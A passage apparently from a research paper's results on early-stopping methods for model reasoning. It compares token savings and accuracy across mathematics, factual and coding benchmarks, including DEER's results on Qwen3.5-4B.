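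The hindsight reference beat full reasoning on every model while using fewer tokens, which suggests that many more tokens could be saved. Part of its lead is luck, however, because it includes correct guesses that no stopping rule could have recognised. Twelve independent guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 97% of the time, although answers from the same trace are far from independent.

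Most methods failed most often by stopping too early, but waiting also carried a risk. After a trace reached a correct answer, 1% to 21% of its later answers were wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. This rate was mostly low on mathematics and often higher on factual and coding questions.

Savings were also smallest on factual and coding questions. A short provisional answer gives little information about an unfinished program, because its first tokens are usually standard setup code. On the factual benchmarks, DEER reduced Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy to 46.5%, compared with 52.4% when the model answered without reasoning, and it used more tokens.
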